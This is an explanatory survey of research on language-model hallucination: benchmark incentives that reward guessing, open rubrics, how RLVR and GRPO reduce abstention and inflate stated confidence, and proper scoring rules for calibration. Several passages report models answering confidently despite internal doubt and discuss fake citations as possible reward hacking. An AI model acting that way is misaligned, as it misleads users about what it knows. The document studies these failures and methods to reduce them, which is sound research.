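The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a simple calibrated model whose error rate comes close to s. It memorises every fact in the training data. When a question is new to it, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response occurs in the training distribution for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This helps explain why adding abstentions to the training text isn't enough. People who write about birthdays mostly know them, so a model that copies how often they answer will also answer when it has no information.

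The formula is less useful for predicting a particular model's rate. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support it, but Miao and Kearns found the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data. *Innovation* (2026) refines the earlier result, arguing that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability.

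Some hallucinations have other causes. Models often invent references, although books and articles are usually mentioned many times and few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. A poor model can also cause letter-counting errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning training, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove some hallucinations, at least when the model can work out the answer.

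### Why does the bound apply only to base models?

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes error-free training data, a single way to write each fact, and test questions like those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when these assumptions fail. But if the calibration assumption fails and δ is large, the bound can fall to zero and allow a model that makes no errors.

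One such model always says "I don't know", which avoids errors but fits its training text very badly. A more useful example, from the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, combines a database of answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because post-training can change how often a model answers and doesn't have to preserve its match to the training text. Santosh Vempala, presenting this work in December 2025, said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

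*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues, who it says proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two are compatible because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a true function. Under that definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination wherever the function has an answer, so a model that can't always be right can still avoid asserting falsehoods.

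### How do benchmarks score "I don't know"?

If post-training can remove these errors, we need another reason why they persist. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. The benchmarks included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields).

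Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

The survey clearly shows that popular benchmarks don't reward abstention. It is weaker evidence about what causes factual hallucinations, because many of these benchmarks test mathematics, programming or following instructions. A habit of guessing on them may or may not carry over to factual questions, such as those about people's birthdays. Some newer scoring methods, including the net score from Artificial Analysis, do subtract points for errors.

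Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gets every answer wrong is perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence. If a model always states 0% confidence but gets every answer right, it has the worst possible calibration even though it never hallucinates.

Results from two of OpenAI's small models show how accuracy scores can hide errors. OpenAI ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, once with the plain questions and once with instructions to guess because errors carried no penalty.

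| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than the other model but makes almost four times as many errors. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for an error is less than about 8% of the credit for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues had made the same comparison in OpenAI's summary of the preprint, using figures from the GPT-5 system card. In those figures, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while the other model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

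When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, which suggests that its earlier, lower score came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. The figures also suggest that it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When guessing, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 but got only 6 more right. If its accuracy on the questions it had already attempted stayed at 43%, its accuracy on the extra ones was about 9%.

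### What happens when the question states the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, if the rule is that a correct answer scores 1 and an error loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. They want existing benchmarks to include such rules, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if it conflicts with the main leaderboards.

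If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle be best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The preprint calls this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to write out a probability.

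The *Nature* paper tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The team used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

The table gives the mean score per question without the consistency check, then with it. In the columns for plain questions, the model wasn't told the scoring rule.

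| Model | Accuracy, plain question | L = 1, plain question | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

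The check lowered ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but it also made 30 fewer errors. If a correct answer earns one point, the check raises GPT-5's score when each error subtracts more than about a quarter of a point.

The check also improved scores when the models weren't told about the penalty (second column of scores). Most of the case for the check therefore depends on errors being penalised, whether or not the model knows it. Stating the rule also led the models to adjust their own behaviour. Without the check, stating it raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

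Abstaining makes no sense at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty, so the team replaced the check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. The resulting gain of one or two points shows the value of a second attempt but provides little evidence about abstention.

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This is good evidence that they were overconfident on these questions, and that telling a model the penalty doesn't by itself make the model respond to it correctly. The results don't rank the four models fairly, because the team used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

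### Does the argument apply to outcome rewards?

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss evaluation, not training rewards. OpenAI writes in its summary of the preprint that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They describe an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, algorithms and models that raise benchmark scores.

Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors, so this selection can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Anthropic has released models that decline many factual questions. The *Nature* paper shows that scoring by accuracy discourages this tradeoff, but it doesn't measure how often developers have avoided it for that reason.

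The argument applies more directly to RLVR, because the usual outcome reward has the same form as a binary benchmark and gives no credit for abstaining. A model that maximised this reward would never abstain if it had any chance of being right.

GRPO shows how training could move a model in that direction. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains one correct guess, nine wrong answers and six abstentions. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +3.87, and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. Training therefore discourages each abstention as much as each error, and strongly reinforces the lucky guess.

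But an argument about the best possible policy doesn't show that training reaches it. In a group of 16 random guesses at a birthday, the chance that at least one is right is about 4%. In the other 96% of groups, every reward is 0 and the question provides no training signal. The incentive is much stronger on questions where guesses often succeed. If the model never abstains at the start, the algorithm also has no abstentions to discourage. The effect on questions outside the training set depends on how the learned behaviour generalises, which the theorem doesn't address.

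Scoring only correct answers encourages a model to answer when it could have abstained, but not to state high confidence in that answer, because a binary reward ignores stated confidence. RLHF may encourage high stated confidence, since human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a bad incentive as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions and twelve open-weight models from different stages of training. Some questions asked for well-known sources, others for obscure ones, and the rest for sources that didn't exist. A model is unlikely to have learned a citation for either an obscure source or a nonexistent one, but only the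 obscure source has a real citation.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, and asking for citations raised it sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. Both results fit the incentive account. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. He adds that the models may have been following the instruction to supply citations. Post-training changes many things at once, so he concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

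### Can models abstain, and would users want them to?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, entirely reject the explanation that models hallucinate because scoring rewards guessing. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, must always produce a next token and so can't withhold an answer. They also argue that its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge or ignorance, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. In their experiments, an external system checked each claim against a structured store of facts and forced the model to abstain when a claim failed the check. They report that this prevented all false answers.

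The claim about withholding an answer isn't convincing, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but only as a pattern in text. In practice, the model only needs to produce that pattern on the right questions. GPT-5-mini largely did so, if its accuracy was about 9% on the questions it declined and 43% on those it answered. An external checker that works perfectly is enough, but its success doesn't show that nothing else could help. Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubts that incentives are a complete cure are more reasonable, because all four frontier models did badly at the higher penalties.

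Wei Xing, an academic who wrote about the preprint for The Conversation in 2025, raises a practical objection. In the version republished by Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he accepts that the proposed thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would damage the user experience, because users want confident answers to any question. He adds that working out whether to answer takes more computation than guessing, so companies have commercial reasons to keep the current approach.

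Open rubrics partly address the point about users, because they don't require every product to be cautious. A benchmark can test the same model at L = 0 and L = 9, and a company can choose the level that suits its customers. Frequent abstention also doesn't obviously make a product fail, since Anthropic's models declined many questions in tests without web access and remained on sale. But Xing may be right that some companies would choose a low threshold if their users disliked abstentions more than errors.

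His point about computation applies well to the consistency check, which needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs only one answer. It applies less to a model that has learned when to abstain, because such a model can decline in one short response.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't eliminate the problem, because accuracy can't reach 100% when some questions have no available answer, such as an unlisted birthday. Binary scoring still favours a guess whenever a search finds nothing useful.

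The most serious limitation of open rubrics, which the team concedes, is that real users rarely say how much harm an error would do. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. The experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both did much better at L = 1 when the question included the rule than when it didn't. A test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use, and if its scores reflected the harm done by different errors, it could also measure whether a model recognises when caution matters. But someone would have to decide how harmful each error is.

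## What does training on correctness alone do to calibration?

How strongly the incentive to guess affects a model depends on how each training update changes the model's probabilities and how much those changes carry over to other questions.

### What does one update do?

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a maths problem. One is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages:

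| Response | Samples | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.125 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these advantages into about +2.65 and −0.38.

To simplify, suppose the model chooses among only seven responses: the correct answer, with a probability of 12.5%, five wrong answers, with 12.5% each, and "I don't know", with 25%. The algorithm changes each response's logit (the score the network converts into a probability) by the response's probability times its advantage times a step size. With a step size of 1, the correct answer rises to 14.0%, the wrong answers fall from 62.5% to 61.7% in total, and "I don't know" falls from 25% to 24.3%.

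"I don't know" loses a larger fraction of its probability than the wrong answers do, because the model samples it twice as often as any single wrong answer. A real network doesn't store a separate number for each response, so these sizes are only illustrative. But the same effect could build up over a training run, since "I don't know" is the same phrase on every question, while wrong answers mostly differ.

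Losing abstentions does no harm on this problem if training continues until the model solves it. It would do harm on questions the model still can't answer, but the reward has no direct effect on those, because every advantage is zero when no sample is correct. A problem with a missing number, for example, never has a correct answer to reward, unless the checker or the reference answer is faulty. So if training on correctness makes a model answer unanswerable questions, the model must have generalized from answerable ones.

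Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, training won't change that answer. The model never receives a reward, so the gradient is zero. They call this a spurious local optimum, although they note in the proof that it is strictly a local minimum, because any shift towards the correct answer would raise the expected reward. The theorem explains why a confident error can survive training, but not why training would produce one.

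### How can the reward change confidence without scoring it?

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) points out that a correctness reward penalizes a confident error no more than an unconfident one. Stated confidence can still change as a side effect. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if the only correct response in a group also includes "95%", training makes "95%" more probable too. If a model tends to state higher confidence when it is correct, training would reinforce high numbers more than low ones. This could raise its average stated confidence, but whether calibration gets worse depends on how much accuracy also rises.

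The reward affects agreement between samples more directly, because the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the responses that the checker accepts. A policy therefore gets the full reward if it puts all its probability on correct responses, whether one or several. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a slightly too strong claim when they conclude that, without a term that encourages variety, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But if the question has only one correct answer, every correct response ends with it, so agreement on the final answer reaches 100% either way.

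At that optimum the model is always right, so 100% agreement between its samples is justified. But a model can also learn to concentrate its samples on one answer to new questions without knowing any more about them. Suppose a model's samples are split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers on each of many questions, and these shares are calibrated, so the most common answer is correct on 50% of the questions, the next on 30% and the last on 20%. A random sample is then correct 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

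If the model now always gives its most common answer, its sampled accuracy rises from 38% to 50%, so the average reward goes up. Agreement rises from 50% to 100%, but the most common answer is still right on only half of the questions. The model has gone from perfect calibration to a 50-point gap between agreement and accuracy, without learning any new facts.

Li and Ng propose almost the opposite mechanism. They argue that when correct answers are rare, the model has to keep its outputs varied to find them, and that varied outputs contain more hallucinations. They also point out that rare rewards make training noisy. If 1% of samples are correct, for example, the variance of the gradient is 99 times its squared mean. This noise can make training unstable, but it doesn't explain why the resulting errors would be confident.

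The measurements by Ma and colleagues fit concentration better. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The direction of this change is more reliable than the reported values, because a confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of about 40% would imply a larger ECE than the team reports for the same test.

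### Do models stop declining to answer?

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on answerable questions changes how models respond to unanswerable ones. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

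They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. One had 600 maths word problems, and another had 246 competition problems that had been altered, for example by deleting a key condition. The third had 1,032 factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?" The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2% or lower, and the highest was 16%. The fall on factual questions is the best evidence that the habit of answering instead of refusing spreads to other subjects, because the training problems were all mathematical.

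However, the models were already poor at refusing before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and 20%, so training removed only a weak tendency. Song and colleagues also counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a response that explained what was missing but then gave an answer counted as a failure. When they added unanswerable problems to the training and rewarded refusals on them, most of the models refused far more often. This suggests that the models could refuse but that ordinary training had not rewarded them for it.

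*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention much more broadly, to include expressing uncertainty or pointing out missing information. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, no known answer, or missing details. For example, the prednisone dose for a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram can't be calculated without the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

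Their most useful comparison for RLVR follows the Tülu 3 models through post-training. The developers released a version after each stage: fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences, and then RLVR on maths and checkable instructions. Recall improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages and fell after RLVR, and results for the larger 70-billion-parameter models were consistent with this. Because each stage starts from the previous one, this is good evidence that the outcome reward caused the drop, although it comes from a single model family. RLVR didn't cause every loss, though. On questions with missing context, recall dropped sharply during fine-tuning.

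The figure people are most likely to quote from *AbstentionBench*, an average drop of 24% in abstention, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1. Other developers made these models by fine-tuning ordinary chat models on written examples of reasoning, so the drop isn't a result about RLVR. The DeepSeek model was trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1 and may have copied a habit that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. But the drop could also come from training on examples that nearly always end in a definite answer.

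These models often recognised the problem in their reasoning but still ended with definite answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. Training may therefore affect whether models report their doubts more than it affects whether they have them.

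*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, gives more mixed results. Reasoning models hallucinated more often overall than non-reasoning models. They abstained more often when asked whether a thing existed, but did substantially worse when the question assumed that it existed and asked for its meaning, date or location. This fits the idea that the models can recognise a gap in their knowledge when the question points to it, but the benchmark compares different kinds of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

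### Do models lose factual accuracy?

The evidence is more mixed for questions that do have answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with their closest available non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The paper grouped the models by whether developers had used reinforcement learning (RL), fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, or both. For eight of the twelve pairs, the table gives the accuracy of the non-reasoning version, then that of the reasoning model.

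| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
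| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

The models trained only with RL are closest to a pure test of outcome rewards, because their developers applied RL directly to base models, without the fine-tuning. All three did worse on TriviaQA, two of them by 20 points or more. But lower accuracy doesn't always mean more false claims. In one example, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line of dialogue from a television series until it ran out of space, and never gave a valid answer. Repeated flawed reasoning appeared in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. So at least some of the drop in accuracy looks like a general breakdown on questions unlike the training problems.

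The gains from combining fine-tuning with RL are also hard to interpret. The "before" version of Qwen3-32B is the same model with its reasoning switched off, so comparing the two can't show any effect of training. Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, although R1's training started from V3's base model. They acknowledge that they analysed released models rather than training their own. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes an open debate over whether models with the complete training pipeline hallucinate more.

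One possible explanation is that training overwrites knowledge as it changes the model's parameters, but the size of the change doesn't predict how much knowledge the model loses. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA with an average parameter change of 0.00004, while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3 points with a change nearly 300 times as large.

Li and Ng reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing some of the same models on three hallucination benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; HalluQA, which is in Chinese; and a HaluEval task in which the model picks the correct answer from two.

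| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 does worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three, which supports their claim that reasoning-oriented RL increases hallucination. But OpenAI's o1 does better than GPT-4o on all three, so the claim doesn't hold for every model they tested. Most of the other reasoning models they tested were fine-tuned on examples from R1. Some of the scores are also implausible. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B picked the correct answer on HaluEval only 11.6% of the time, when random guessing would give about 50%, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

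Li and Ng's more informative experiment used a different reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with supporting Wikipedia passages. An automatic checker scored each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng added the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. They also reversed the advantage of contradicted sentences in successful responses, so that training no longer reinforced false steps that happened to precede a correct answer. In unsuccessful responses, they reversed the advantage of supported sentences.

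After this training, the base model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The trained model also scored higher on HaluEval than a model trained on the same questions with only the correctness reward. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to damage factual accuracy, although this reward requires evidence that can be checked sentence by sentence.

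*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, also reports that reasoning models hallucinated substantially more than their non-reasoning counterparts in long answers. RL with a reward for precision, detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks. The reward needed all three parts because models trained for factual precision alone learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers.

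### What happens to confidence itself?

GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. This result is only historical background here, because that training relied on human feedback.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but models post-trained with reinforcement learning were not, and neither were models that reasoned before answering. They attribute good calibration to the model's ability to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, which is much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation. The post-trained models were again general chat models trained with several methods.

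Two 2026 papers provide cleaner comparisons because each team measured Qwen3-8B's confidence before and after training it with GRPO. Both teams used DeepScaleR for maths, and Fan and colleagues also trained separate models on programming problems. The table also includes the one result from Yao and colleagues that compares a base model with a version trained only by RL.

| Study and test | Confidence measured by | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
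|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | Stated confidence | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | Stated confidence | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 |
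| Yao and colleagues, trivia | Agreement of 10 samples | 54.5% → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 | Not reported |

Both GRPO papers describe RLVR as a cause of overconfidence, but ECE fell in all four of their comparisons, probably mainly because accuracy rose. Average confidence can exceed average accuracy by no more than the ECE, so in the maths test by Fan and colleagues, the average stated confidence was at most 91% both before and after training. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, which is likely at these levels, the model kept stating about 90% confidence while its accuracy rose from 44% to 71%.

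The same calculation for Ma and colleagues suggests that average stated confidence rose from about 0.90 to 0.95. Accuracy rose by more, so ECE still fell. Training appears to have made the model more overconfident if we look only at the rise in confidence, but to have fixed part of the problem if we look only at the fall in ECE.

To deal with this, Ma and colleagues also report a calibration error for only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, this error can never be larger than ECE, yet after training it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The numbers make sense if the team averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. In that case, the rise means that the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in those bins, but it doesn't show that more of the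 model's answers were overconfident.

In the study by Yao and colleagues, ECE got worse when accuracy on trivia fell. It also got worse for two models fine-tuned only on reasoning examples, from about 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and from about 0.11 to 0.13 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. ECE improved from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training and gained accuracy.

Discrimination tracked accuracy less closely. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, stated confidence after GRPO had an AUROC of 0.532, so it was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues found that AUROC improved to 0.775 on maths, although the results varied considerably between their three training runs. Their model also stated only a handful of different confidence values. The base model already did this before GRPO, so the reward can't have caused it, but a correctness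 reward wouldn't encourage finer distinctions either.

### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts to state their confidence on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 cases. The team attributes this to behaviors such as exploring alternatives and backtracking, because calibration got worse when they removed these from the reasoning. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

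That last result suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning a model does before it states a number, not from the reward that trained it. If a model tries two methods and gets different answers, it has evidence of its uncertainty that it wouldn't have if it had answered immediately. Outcome rewards could therefore help calibration indirectly by teaching models to check their work.

Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made this worse. When they asked models to review their own reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart, as Yoon and colleagues found, and still be badly overconfident. But the two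 studies disagree about whether longer reasoning helps.

Experiments that change only the amount of reasoning mostly find small effects on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) scores answers against a reference world in which the truth is known. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at its high reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting, mainly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. In *PhantomBench*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less with a medium reasoning budget than with a low one.

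Abstention seems more sensitive. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its abstention got worse on one set of unanswerable maths problems and didn't improve on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for o1 were mixed. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that information is missing, but also to invent it and carry on.

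### Why do the studies disagree?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. Ma and colleagues found that training raised the error in overconfident bins for token probabilities but lowered it for stated confidence, in the same model on the same problems. Agreement between samples, another measure, can rise simply because the model has concentrated on one answer. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Yoon, Mei, and Fan and colleagues all used stated confidence, as did Ma and colleagues in half of their comparison.

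The task probably matters more. RLVR trains models on maths and code, so their accuracy in these subjects rises and ECE tends to fall, even if they remain just as confident. The improvement also carried over between the two subjects. When Fan and colleagues tested their code-trained models on maths, accuracy was 56% and ECE was 0.335, compared with 44% and 0.472 for the untrained model. On trivia, extra maths practice can't supply missing facts, and on unanswerable questions the model can't give a correct answer, so a greater willingness to answer only adds errors.

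Both sides could therefore be right about the same model. Training on correctness could improve its ECE on a maths benchmark and also make it answer more questions it should decline. Most of the calibration studies here couldn't detect the second effect, because every question in their tests had a correct answer. The abstention studies mostly didn't measure how confident the models were in the answers they gave.

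Fine-tuning before RL, the mix of training questions, and rewards for factual accuracy also seem to affect calibration, although only some of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. Smaller details may matter too. Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used the same model, maths collection and basic algorithm, yet AUROC for stated confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. The two groups trained for different lengths of time and used different test problems, and neither paper shows which difference was responsible.

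## Which reward makes an honest statement of confidence pay best?

A correctness reward ignores the model's stated confidence, so researchers have tried rewards that depend on both correctness and confidence. They have to choose the formula carefully so that the reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest and the model has no reason to answer wrongly.

### Which scores favour honest numbers?

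Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. As before, q is the stated confidence and a is the result, 1 or 0. If the reward is −(q − a)², the model gets −(1 − q)² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong. Its expected reward is:

E(q) = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this function is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected reward peaks at q = p. Multiplying out the brackets shows the same thing in another way:

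E(q) = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Once the model has chosen its answer, its stated confidence q affects only the first term, which is largest when q = p. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21 if it states 70% confidence, −0.25 if it states 90% and −0.30 if it states 100%.

This reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Glenn Brier published the score in 1950, in a paper on verifying weather forecasts. Another common choice is the logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one:

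E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, the slope of its expected logarithmic score with respect to q is (p − q)/(q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the expected score peaks at q = p, as it does under the Brier score. But the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −9.2 at 99.99%, while the worst possible Brier score is −1.

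Some sensible-looking penalties don't have this property. If the reward is −|q − a|, the expected reward changes with q at a constant rate of 2p − 1, so the model does best by reporting 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.40 if it reports 100% and −0.48 if it honestly reports 60%.

Gneiting and Raftery call a proper score strictly proper if the honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other forecast (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, technical report 2005, journal article 2007). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to McCarthy's 1956 work. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of his result.

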